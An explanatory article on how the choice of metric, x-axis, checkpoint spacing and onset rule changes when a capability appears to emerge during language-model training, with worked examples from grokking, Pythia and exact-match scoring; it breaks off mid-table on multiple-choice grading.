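# How the Choice of Metric and X-Axis Changes When a Capability Appears to Emerge in Training

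## Training curves and the appearance of capabilities

In machine learning, emergence is the appearance of a skill that earlier or smaller versions of a model lacked, such as adding three-digit numbers or continuing a repeated pattern. Researchers usually date it by plotting a test score against some measure of training progress. The onset of the capability is the point where the score first rises above its lowest level. This point depends on both what the model has learned and which score and measure of progress the researcher plots. Anyone who wants to test a model for dangerous skills during training needs to know how much those choices affect the onset.

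### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. They start out random, and a number called the seed fixes both their starting values and the order of the training data. During the run the model reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly it did. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, write it for a text of n tokens as

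loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token j | all tokens before j)

which is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, and certainty costs nothing. To go the other way, take exp(−loss): a loss of 2.2 means a typical probability of about 0.11 for the right token. Because the loss averages over everything in the text, it can fall smoothly while one particular skill stands still or shoots up.

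A training step is one update of the model's weights. The computer takes a batch of text and calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss. The optimizer (the update rule) then moves the weights a little in those directions, and the learning rate sets how far. Pythia, a family of open research models, trained for 143,000 steps. The first training stage of OLMo 3, a newer open model, took 1,413,814 steps, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

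Researchers test a model at checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training, rather than after every step. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints: one before training, one at every power of two up to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used 27 of them, spaced 10,000 steps apart late in the run. A skill that the model learned between two of these checkpoints would first appear in the results at the later one.

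Two more quantities matter later on. The weight norm is the distance of the weights from zero:

‖W‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

so a network with just two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. Weight decay is a rule that shrinks the weights a little at every step, on top of whatever the loss demands. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, which amounts to multiplying each decayed weight by 0.999 per step. With nothing pushing back, that would halve the weights in about 690 steps. In practice the loss does push back. In their small networks the norm climbs while the network memorizes its training examples (in one run it peaks near step 340) and then slowly falls. The step count only ever goes up, but the norm can pass the same value twice.

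### Scoring a checkpoint

To score a capability at a checkpoint, a researcher loads the saved weights and, without updating them, grades the model's answers to test questions. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* for open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, at about 20 checkpoints each. They wrote 91 small tasks. One requires the "-ing" form of a verb, such as "running" for "run", and a composite version requires that form in capitals. They graded by exact match, so "runing" scores zero, as gibberish would. Exact match and ordinary accuracy are thresholded metrics. A continuous metric changes gradually with the model's output probabilities, and the simplest one is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

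A checkpoint from the middle of a run can continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions, so it may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. Li and colleagues gave each of their ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model light instruction training before testing it, while Liu and colleagues relied on worked examples in the prompt. The score therefore depends on both the checkpoint and the method used to get an answer from it.

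### Emergence with scale and emergence during training

"When does the capability appear?" can mean either how large a model must be to have the capability after training, or at what point in a single training run the capability appears.

Most of the literature on emergence began with the question of model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that this is the most common definition in academic work. Each point in the graphs of Wei and colleagues is a separate finished model, and the horizontal axis shows training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs). On a test of short addition, subtraction and multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models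 score close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then jump at 2·10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models jump at 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters). Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed, since better data may lower it. The graph also doesn't show when during its training the 13-billion-parameter model became able to do arithmetic.

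A capability can appear abruptly during training but show almost no abrupt change with model size. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training and measured in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts text when it has more of the preceding text. Their score is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. It improves abruptly early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that the change happens at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and that the two losses then differ by roughly 0.4 units, much the same across sizes. By Wei's definition, this ability emerges only between one layer and two, if at all, although its jump during training is one of the clearest on record.

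Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined both model size and training step. They took Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, and gave them prompts such as a sequence of numbers that starts to repeat. They counted a model as having the capability once it gave the correct next token the highest probability. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size acquired the capability, but some runs of smaller models never did. Among the runs that succeeded, the step at which the capability appeared varied a good deal with the seed, and larger models acquired it earlier on average.

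This suggests one way an effect of training time could look like an effect of size. If small models tend to acquire a skill late and every run stops at step 143,000, some small runs stop before the skill appears, and comparing the finished models shows only that small models lack it. The experiment can't show whether the failed runs would have succeeded with more steps. The random seed also affects the comparison. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that at a fixed size some seeds can succeed at a task while others fail, and that the same series of sizes can show a smooth trend or a sudden one depending on the seeds. A graph with one model per size doesn't show this variation.

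### Why results about size carry over only in part

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that findings about model size are relevant to training. Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted each checkpoint's score on twelve benchmarks against its loss. The points from all three sizes fell on the same curve. On MMLU (multiple-choice examination questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a Chinese counterpart of each, all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then improved. If this holds, a half-trained large model and a fully trained small one with equal loss will score about the same, and a threshold found by comparing sizes can be converted, using the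 loss, into a point in a training run. Du and colleagues claim this relationship between loss and score only for a fixed data set, tokenization and architecture.

Translating by compute or token count works less well because of the learning rate. Many runs use a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate peaks early and then declines, typically to a tenth of its peak by the planned end. Much of the improvement in loss comes from that decline, so a checkpoint halfway through a long run, when the learning rate is still high, has a worse loss than a model whose schedule was planned to finish there. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), the best model at each step count was the one whose schedule ended at that step. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives the rule of thumb that performance suffers noticeably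 once the planned schedule is more than 25% longer than the actual run. So if finished models show a capability when trained on at least 100 billion tokens, a checkpoint at 100 billion tokens of a much longer run may not have it yet. In that case, the onset predicted from the size study would be too early.

The learning rate schedule can also produce a rise in scores. When *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* held the learning rate constant and lowered it only in a short final phase, the loss dropped sharply in that phase, and some benchmark scores of a 1-billion-parameter model rose slightly. Comparing finished models would not show this rise, because each has already been through its final phase. To account for the schedule, Du and colleagues trained 28 further models from scratch, each with a schedule that ended at its own token count, and the points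 still fell largely on the same curves of score against loss. Plotting scores against loss therefore seems to remove most of the schedule effect that remains when they are plotted against tokens or compute.

The order in which skills appear is more consistent across models than the timing. Liu and colleagues ranked their tasks by the checkpoint at which each model first passed a fixed accuracy. The rankings agreed closely across models, with an average correlation of 0.81 (1 would be perfect agreement), though the absolute times differed. This agreement held for a fixed accuracy threshold but not for one set relative to each model's own best score.

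### The two axes of a training curve

It helps to think of a training curve as having three ingredients. Underneath is a latent quantity z, something about the model that changes as training proceeds, such as the probability it gives to the correct answer. The metric m turns z into a score, which is the y-axis. A measure of progress x supplies the horizontal position. At step t the curve passes through the point

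( x(t), m(z(t)) )

and only z belongs to the model's skill. Take an invented run in which the probability of the correct token rises by 0.1 with every doubling of the step count, while the strongest wrong token stays at 0.35.

| Step | Probability of correct token | Score if only the top token counts | Position on a linear step axis from 0 to 16,000 | Position on a logarithmic axis from 1,000 to 16,000 |
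| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0 | 6% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0 | 13% | 25% |
| 4,000 | 0.30 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 0.40 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 16,000 | 0.50 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The probability rises in a straight line on the logarithmic axis, while on the linear axis it rises steeply at first and then gradually flattens. The thresholded score jumps between steps 4,000 and 8,000 on both axes, and all four plots correctly show the same run.

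A thresholded metric can stay flat while the underlying quantity rises, then show the whole gain within a few checkpoints, which makes the capability appear to emerge later and more suddenly. Changing the x-axis can stretch or shrink the distance between checkpoints. If the quantity on the x-axis rises and then falls during training, as the weight norm does, the curve can double back on itself.

Researchers dispute how much of the emergence reported in the literature results from the choice of metric. That choice cannot explain all of it, because in Baherwani and colleagues' runs the probability of the correct token, a continuous metric, also jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. Researchers must also choose a rule for reading an onset off the curve. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), for instance, defines the onset as the first bend in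 a fitted line of three straight pieces. It plots the same training curves once against the number of updates and once against the number of tokens.

### Grokking, the laboratory example

The standard laboratory example of a late jump is grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the usual architecture for language models) on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They trained it on half of all possible equations and tested it on the other half. The network got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of success on the test equations until step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. Memorization takes up the first thousandth of the plot on a linear axis,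 but half of it on a logarithmic axis starting at step 1.

Power and colleagues set up that extreme run to show how late generalization can begin. With more training data, the two accuracy curves tend to move together. The setting is small enough to repeat on a single graphics processor, and the right answer to every question is known, so researchers can vary one thing at a time and even work out what the network is computing. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked this out for addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Test accuracy jumped after around 10,000 passes through the training data, but two quantities they computed from the network's internal workings had been improving continuously before the jump. These are good candidates for the latent quantity z. Nobody could have plotted them during that first run, though, because they came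 from studying the finished network, which the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes is true of such measures in general.

Researchers have also changed the horizontal axis. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against weight norm instead of steps, and typically got an L-shaped curve for the training data and a U-shaped one for the test data.

It is harder to say whether large language models grok. Li and colleagues report that they do, but at different times for different groups of training text. The loss on each group settles at a low value, and scores on related benchmark questions rise later. The original grokking experiments measured training and test performance with the same metric on the same kind of question. Li and colleagues instead compare a continuous loss on training text with benchmark scores, many of which are thresholded, so part of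 the delay could come from the change of metric.

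## Turning a training curve into an onset time

A statement such as "the skill appeared at step 14,000" comes from a rule that reduces a training curve to one number. Researchers use several such rules, and each can fail in a different way. In the formulas below, f(t) is the score at training step t.

### Crossing a threshold

The simplest rule fixes a score c and takes the first step at which the model reaches it:

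onset = min { t : f(t) ≥ c }

When the metric is a loss, the onset is the first time it falls below a threshold. Baherwani and colleagues used this definition for small transformers trained to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change by fixed local rules. They counted the initial plateau as over when the loss first fell below 1.3. Training stopped after 10,000 steps, so a model that never reached that threshold counts as 10,000, which is only a lower bound on its true onset time.

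With a noisy score, one lucky checkpoint is enough to trigger the rule. On a test of 100 four-option questions, pure guessing scores 25% on average. If c is 35%, a guessing model reaches it at about 1.6% of checkpoints. Over 50 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false onset is 56% if the guesses at different checkpoints are independent. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to guess alike, so the real chance is lower. Requiring several consecutive checkpoints to reach c makes a false onset less likely, but this helps less when neighbours guess alike.

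### The break point

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of the language model BERT, look for the sharpest bend in the curve instead of a fixed height:

break(f, Δ) = argmax over t of [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps, and the second is the gain over the previous Δ steps. "Argmax" means the t that makes the first minus the second largest. The rule picks the point where improvement speeds up most, which is near the start of a jump. On a falling loss curve, the same formula picks the point where a steep fall levels off, so finding the start of the drop requires applying it to −f.

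The formula always returns an onset time, even for a straight line with a little noise. It also amplifies the noise, because it combines three scores and counts the middle one twice. If each score has an independent standard error of 5 percentage points, the quantity it maximizes has a standard error of √6 × 5, or about 12 points. A larger Δ makes a real bend easier to distinguish from noise, but makes the estimate of when it occurs less precise.

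Unevenly spaced checkpoints cause a different error. Suppose accuracy rises in a straight line, by one point every 100 steps, and the available checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. The gain is 4.9 points over the first gap and 10 points over the second, so a researcher who compares neighbouring checkpoints will wrongly conclude that improvement sped up. Comparing gains over equal numbers of steps avoids this error. Where no checkpoint exists at the required distance, Chen and colleagues infer the missing value from the checkpoints they have.

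### The midpoint of a fitted curve

Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fit an S-shaped curve to the whole accuracy record and read the date from the fit:

A(t) = a · Erf( s · (t − t*) ) + b

Erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The constants a and b stretch and shift it to match the range of the score. Accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 uses a = b = 1/2, and a yes-or-no task where guessing scores 50% uses a = 1/4 and b = 3/4. (The paper's general expression for a and b gives other values, but the paper uses these in its fits, and they produce the right range.) The two numbers left to estimate are the midpoint t*, which is the step at which accuracy is halfway between its lowest and highest values, and the steepness s. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where its slope is 2as/√π.

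Because grokking involves two curves, Miller and colleagues fit the training and test accuracies separately and compare them:

relative grokking gap: m = (t*_test − t*_train) / t*_train

relative sharpness: R = s_test / s_train

If training accuracy has its midpoint at step 500 with s = 1/200, and test accuracy has its midpoint at step 20,000 with s = 1/8,000, then m is 39 and R is 0.025. The delay between the midpoints is 39 times as long as training accuracy took to reach its midpoint, and the training curve is 40 times as steep as the test curve. Counting tokens instead of steps at a constant batch size multiplies every time by the same factor, so it changes the absolute slopes but not m or R.

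Miller and colleagues tried these measures on a simplified linear model and on a small network that had to compute the parity of some bits and ignore the rest. In both, runs with a larger relative gap had lower relative and absolute sharpness. So the runs with the longest delay had the gentlest rise, even though grokking is usually described as a sudden late jump.

The fit is best near the midpoint, so t* can be accurate even when the fitted curve poorly estimates when the score left its floor. If training accuracy jumps almost immediately, its curve has no real S-shape, and t*_train is close to zero, which makes m very large. A curve with two jumps causes a worse problem. Suppose accuracy rises to 50% at step 5,000, stays there until step 15,000 and then rises to 100%. The fitted midpoint is step 10,000, when the score isn't changing.

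### The first correct token

For tasks with a one-token answer, the rule can be a contest between tokens. Write x for the prompt, y* for the correct next token and p_t for the model's probabilities at step t. Then

onset = min { t : argmax over y of p_t(y | x) = y* }

Baherwani and colleagues use binary search to date capabilities in the Pythia models. They test a checkpoint in the middle, move to the earlier half if the answer is right and to the later half if it is wrong, and repeat. With 154 checkpoints, this takes at most eight tests. They then date the capability to the midpoint between the first correct checkpoint and the one before it.

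The search works only if a model keeps getting the answer right after the first time it does so. Baherwani and colleagues checked this for their tasks. If a model got the answer right at step 3,000, wrong at 5,000 and right again at 40,000, the search would return 40,000.

The onset date also depends on the competing tokens. The rule can give an onset date even when the correct token has become no more likely, for example if its probability stays at 0.30 while that of the strongest wrong token falls from 0.35 to 0.25. Baherwani and colleagues also found that different prompts for the same task gave different dates, which is partly why they analysed prompts one at a time.

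### One curve, several dates

This example uses an invented run with a very large test set, where accuracy is the share of prompts whose most likely next token is correct. Accuracy follows the S-curve above exactly, from 0 to 100%, with its midpoint at step 20,000 and s = 1/8,000. There is no noise, the model keeps answering a prompt correctly once it has done so, and there is a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

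| Rule | Setting | Onset (step) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First crossing | 5% accuracy | 11,000 |
| First crossing | 50% accuracy | 20,000 |
| First crossing | 95% accuracy | 30,000 |
| Break point | Δ = 1,000 | 14,000 |
| Break point | Δ = 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Fitted S-curve | midpoint | 20,000 |
| First correct token | a prompt learned before 90% of the others | 12,500 |
| First correct token | a prompt learned after 90% of the others | 27,500 |

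Two researchers could agree on every score in the run and still report onset times that differ by a factor of almost three. The break point falls where accuracy is about 14%, close to what most people would call the start of the rise. The first-correct-token rule can give almost any time on the curve, because under these assumptions the accuracy curve is a running count of the prompts whose onset has passed.

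The rules give closer onset times when the jump is steeper. With s ten times larger, the curve crosses 5% at about step 19,000 and 95% at about step 21,000, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

### Scores for abruptness

BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, has two scores that describe how abruptly performance improves without giving a date. Zhao and colleagues set out the formulas. For scores y₁, y₂, … in order of model size,

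linearity = I / root mean square of the differences between neighbouring scores

breakthroughness = I / root median square of the same differences

where I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes first. A steady climb of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 scores 5 on both. For the sequence 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.98, 1, linearity falls to 2.4 and breakthroughness rises to 50. The one large difference dominates the mean but leaves the median at 0.02.

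The formulas use only the order of the sizes. If a researcher applied the scores to a training run, stretching the x-axis would not change them, but adding checkpoints would. Saving checkpoints twice as often during a steady climb halves the differences between neighbouring checkpoints, so both scores double. In a long run with one early jump, most neighbouring checkpoints lie on the flat parts, and the median difference is mainly noise. A test with more questions would reduce that noise and so raise breakthroughness, even if the jump stayed the same. If the median difference is zero, breakthroughness is undefined.

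Nor do the scores belong to the task alone, since both varied with the seed in the runs of Zhao and colleagues.

### How checkpoint spacing limits the date

A saved run shows only that a capability appeared somewhere between two checkpoints. If the last failure is at step t₁ and the first success is at step t₂, the midpoint estimate of the onset can be off by up to (t₂ − t₁)/2. Pythia's checkpoints are at powers of two at first, where this error can reach t₁/2, and then every 1,000 steps, where it can reach 500 steps.

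| Last failure | First success | Midpoint | Largest error | Error as share of midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 512 | 384 | 128 steps | 33% |
| 512 | 1,000 | 756 | 244 steps | 32% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 steps | 33% |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 10,500 | 500 steps | 4.8% |
| 142,000 | 143,000 | 142,500 | 500 steps | 0.35% |

The earliest onsets are known to within the fewest steps, but the late onsets are the most precise relative to the time elapsed, which is what a logarithmic axis shows.

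The wide spacing of Pythia's checkpoints around step 1,000 matters because in-context learning may emerge near there. Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning improved abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives Pythia's batch size as 2,097,152 tokens, so the same token counts would fall at about steps 1,190 and 2,380. Only one Pythia checkpoint, at step 2,000, lies between them. Olsson and colleagues studied different models, so the timing may not carry over to Pythia, but a change of that length could look like a single jump across Pythia's checkpoints even if it happened smoothly.

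Other public runs save checkpoints even less often. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models turn their internal state into next-token predictions, needed several checkpoints around step 1,000 and rejected most of the available suites. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes at 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart. If something happens in the first few billion tokens of such a run, the checkpoints can show only that it happened before the first one was saved.

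Researchers often use only some of the available checkpoints to save work. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 of Pythia's 154, spaced roughly evenly in the logarithm of the step. The last two are at steps 96,000 and 143,000, so if a change happens between them, estimating its time as the midpoint could be off by up to 23,500 steps, compared with up to 500 with the full set.

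*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) uses a schedule that spreads the precision more evenly. The gap between checkpoints grows in a straight line with the step count t:

gap(t) = 100 + 0.0249 · t

This schedule gives 222 checkpoints over a million steps. At step 1,000, the gap between checkpoints is about 125 steps, compared with 1,000 for Pythia. At step 100,000, it is about 2,600 steps. From step 10,000 onwards, the gap stays between 2.5% and 3.5% of the steps already taken.

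Measuring each checkpoint more finely doesn't remove the limit. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which tracks concepts in a model's neurons through training, almost every change between neighbouring checkpoints was larger than the smallest change the method could resolve, but the method could date those changes only to within 1,000 steps. Wide spacing can also change what a researcher finds. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) extracts the main patterns of change from the differences between checkpoints of a small network. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the five leading patterns found with checkpoints 100 steps apart overlapped by 0.85 with those found at 200-step spacing and by 0.53 with those found at 1,000-step spacing.

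A coarse grid distorts both the position and the width of a sharp transition. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) studies a transition along a different axis, the number of adjustable values that a fixed random map turns into all of a network's weights. In one simplified test case with 4,096 weights, the chance of success passed 50% at 114 values and rose from 10% to 90% within a span of 12. If the researchers had tried only 64 and 128, they would have seen failure at 64 and success at 128. A straight line between these points puts the midpoint at 96 and the width at 51. The position would be off by more than the true width of the transition, and a sharp change would look gradual. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by bracketing the transition with a coarse grid and then using a denser grid inside the bracket.

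The second pass requires repeating the training between two checkpoints exactly. This takes the saved weights and optimizer state, the same data in the same order, and deterministic computation. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, met these conditions for a small transformer that learns addition modulo 97. Truong ran the same continuation twice from each of three checkpoints and required the weights, optimizer state and raw outputs to match bit for bit. Matching accuracies would not have been enough, since two runs that have diverged can round to the same accuracy. The alternative is to test during the original run, as Baherwani and colleagues did every ten steps in their own 5,000-step runs, which reduces the maximum error to five steps.

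### How the number of test questions limits the date

A test with n questions can't show an accuracy between 0 and 1/n. If the model answers a share p of all such questions correctly, the chance that a random set of n contains no success is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 1% chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about 37% of the time. If a model gets none of n questions right, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, which is 3% for 100 questions. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds once in a thousand times, a tester needs about 3,000 questions.

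If onset is defined as the first score above zero, a small test set can delay it. Suppose the true success rate is 0.1% at step 1,000 and doubles each time the step count doubles. If the tester draws 100 fresh questions at each checkpoint, there is about an even chance that steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 all score zero. With 10,000 questions, the same model's results at step 1,000 would almost certainly include some successes. In the extreme case of a single-prompt test, the score can only be 0 or 1, so any change in the curve is a jump, however gradually the probability of the right answer grew.

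Accuracy can miss a change even when the test set is large. Truong had about 4,700 test sums and wanted to measure how a brief increase in weight decay affected the network 500 steps later. At that point, 61% of the checkpoints had an accuracy below 1% and 14% had one above 99%, so for most of them accuracy would have been the same with or without the increase. Truong compared the logarithm of the test loss instead.

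## How all-or-nothing scoring delays and sharpens an onset

A score that counts only fully correct answers can stay near zero while the model gets more of each answer right. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this to argue that many reported jumps were produced by the researchers' choice of score. The paper compares models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of a single run.

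### From a smooth loss to a late rise

The argument starts from scaling laws, the observation that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. For a model with N weights, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo write the loss per token as

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

They use this formula only for illustration, and any smooth fall would do. Since exp(−loss) is the probability of the right token, per-token accuracy is

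p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now take a task with an answer of L tokens, such as a sum with L digits, and give a point only if every token matches. If the tokens are right or wrong independently of each other, their probabilities multiply:

exact match ≈ p^L

For a ten-token answer, a per-token accuracy of 50% gives an exact-match score of 0.1%. At 80% the score is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%.

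The same outputs look different under token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer. Ignoring insertions and deletions, this is about

edit distance ≈ L · (1 − p)

so it falls in a straight line as p rises.

Averaged over many answers, exact match is also a smooth function of p, but it curves steeply upward. Its slope is L · p^(L−1). For ten tokens, one more percentage point of per-token accuracy adds about 0.02 percentage points of exact match at p = 0.5 and almost ten near p = 1. On a small test set, the low part of the curve is hard to distinguish from zero.

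### One run, three onset times

Take an invented training run in which the per-token error at step t, from step 1,000 onwards, is

1 − p(t) = (t/1000)^(−0.5)

The error rate halves every time the step count quadruples. This power law describes the error rate rather than the loss, but the two are nearly equal once errors are rare.

| Step | Per-token accuracy | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Wrong tokens per 20-token answer |
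| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 29% | 0.2% | under 0.001% | 14.1 |
| 4,000 | 50% | 3.1% | under 0.001% | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 68% | 15% | 0.05% | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 59% | 12% | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 97% | 85% | 53% | 0.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

If the onset is the step at which exact match reaches 50%, the formula for it is

onset = 1000 / (1 − 0.5^(1/L))²

which gives about 4,000 steps for a one-token answer, 59,700 for five tokens and 862,000 for twenty. The model is the same in all three cases, and so is its per-token accuracy at every step. Between steps 2,000 and 10,000, the number of wrong tokens in a twenty-token answer falls by more than half, but a test of 1,000 such questions at step 10,000 would still have a 61% chance of scoring exactly zero.

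For long answers, the onset in this example grows roughly with the square of the length. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, derive a general version. If the error on one part of an answer is at most a · t^(−r), then exact match on k independent parts will have reached a score τ by

t = (k · a / (1 − τ))^(1/r)

This bound is k^(1/r) times the bound for a single part, or k² times when r = 0.5, as in the example. Alpay and Alakkad describe it as the earliest possible crossing, but their proof shows that it is the latest. For the invented run, the bound is 100,000 steps for five tokens and 1.6 million for twenty, and the true onsets come well before these limits.

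Alpay and Alakkad also looked for the effect in trained models. They tested a panel of weak to mid-range language models on problems whose answers had several fields, and graded the answers both by exact match and with partial credit. Exact match stayed near zero until a single system succeeded, while the partial-credit score rose smoothly across the panel. They compared finished models, so the result doesn't show the effect within a training run.

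Whether all-or-nothing scoring also makes the rise steeper depends on how per-token accuracy approaches 100%. For a twenty-token answer, exact match climbs from 5% to 95% as per-token accuracy goes from 86.1% to 99.7%. If per-token accuracy rose in a straight line from 0 to 100% over 100,000 steps, that climb in exact match would take about 13,700 steps, compared with 44,000 for a five-token answer and 90,000 for a one-token answer.

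In the power-law run, per-token accuracy rises more slowly as it nears 100%, so a longer answer makes the score's rise more gradual. The one-token score goes from 5% to 95% between steps 1,100 and 400,000. The twenty-token score takes from step 51,700 to about step 152 million to do the same, which is a longer climb even when measured as the ratio of the last step to the first. Exact match also adds a flat start in this run. The one-token score begins to rise just after step 1,000, but the twenty-token score is still below 1% at step 23,000. A longer answer therefore always delays the onset, but it sharpens the rise only if the model improves quickly over the last few points of per-token accuracy.

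### When token errors depend on each other

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge in a footnote that token errors are not independent, and defend the assumption on the grounds that it gives curves like the published ones. They also treat the error rate as the same for every token, which they call empirically false. An exact version of the formula needs neither assumption:

exact match = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L

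where q_j is the probability that token j is right given that all the earlier tokens are right. The trouble comes from replacing all of these with one average.

The same average per-token accuracy can produce very different exact-match scores, depending on how the errors are distributed. Suppose per-token accuracy is 90% and each answer has five tokens. If errors are independent, the exact-match score is 59%. If all the errors fall in the same tenth of the answers, it is 90%, and if no answer contains more than one error, it is 50%. With twenty-token answers, the score can range from 0 to 90%, and it is 12% if errors are independent.

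Errors often cluster because some questions are harder than others. Suppose the model gets every token right on half the questions and 80% of tokens right on the other half. Average per-token accuracy is still 90%, but exact match on twenty-token answers is 51%, almost all of it from the easy half. The onset on this test therefore depends mainly on when the model learns to answer the easy questions.

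An early error can also make later ones more likely, because a model predicts each token from the text it has already written. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models this process, adding up errors along the output. Under exact match, the first wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, so later errors don't change the score. They do lower per-token accuracy if the tester measures it on the model's own output. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.9 until its first mistake, and gets every token after that wrong, its exact-match score on five tokens is 59%. Only 74% of its tokens are right, however, and raising 0.74 to the fifth power gives an estimate of just 22%. The tester can avoid this underestimate by supplying the correct earlier tokens and asking only for the next one, as is done when computing the training loss. Per-token accuracy is then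 90%, and raising 0.9 to the fifth power gives 59% again.

Long answers raise a different problem. If each token has a 1% chance of error, an independent-error model gets a 100-token answer right only 37% of the time, and some researchers have used this calculation to argue that language models can't produce long correct outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that a small number of key tokens carry most of the risk, and proposes

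exact match ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_other)^(n−k)

for an answer of n tokens, k of which are key tokens. If ten key tokens each have a 5% error rate and all the others have 0.01%, a 100-token answer is right 59% of the time. Doubling its length without adding key tokens leaves the figure at 59%. A single average error rate would predict a fall from 60% to 36%. What delays the onset, on this model, is the number of places where the answer can easily go wrong, and a longer answer need not have more of them.

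The dependence between token errors can also change during training. If per-token accuracy stayed at 90% while the errors on five-token answers went from independent to fully clustered, exact match would rise from 59% to 90%. Someone who assumed independence and took the L-th root of the exact-match score would wrongly infer that per-token accuracy had improved. Measuring per-token accuracy directly avoids this mistake.

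### Multiple-choice grading

The length of the answer can't explain a jump on a multiple-choice question, because the answer may be a single letter. The threshold there comes from competition between the options, as under the first-correct-token rule. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, follow the score through each step of its calculation. The first step is the model's probability for the correct option among everything it could write. The next step is to discard everything except the options on offer and rescale:

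share of correct option = p(correct) / sum of p over all options

The model scores 1 on the question if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. A share above one half guarantees a point, but below that, the result depends on how the wrong options divide the rest.

Their example is a four-option question on which the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the answer counts as right. If one wrong option gets all 0.6, the answer counts as wrong. Two training runs can therefore assign the same probabilities to the correct option and have very different onsets, as in this invented case:

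| Step | Correct option, both runs | Strongest wrong option, run A | Score, run A | Strongest wrong option, run B | Score, run B |
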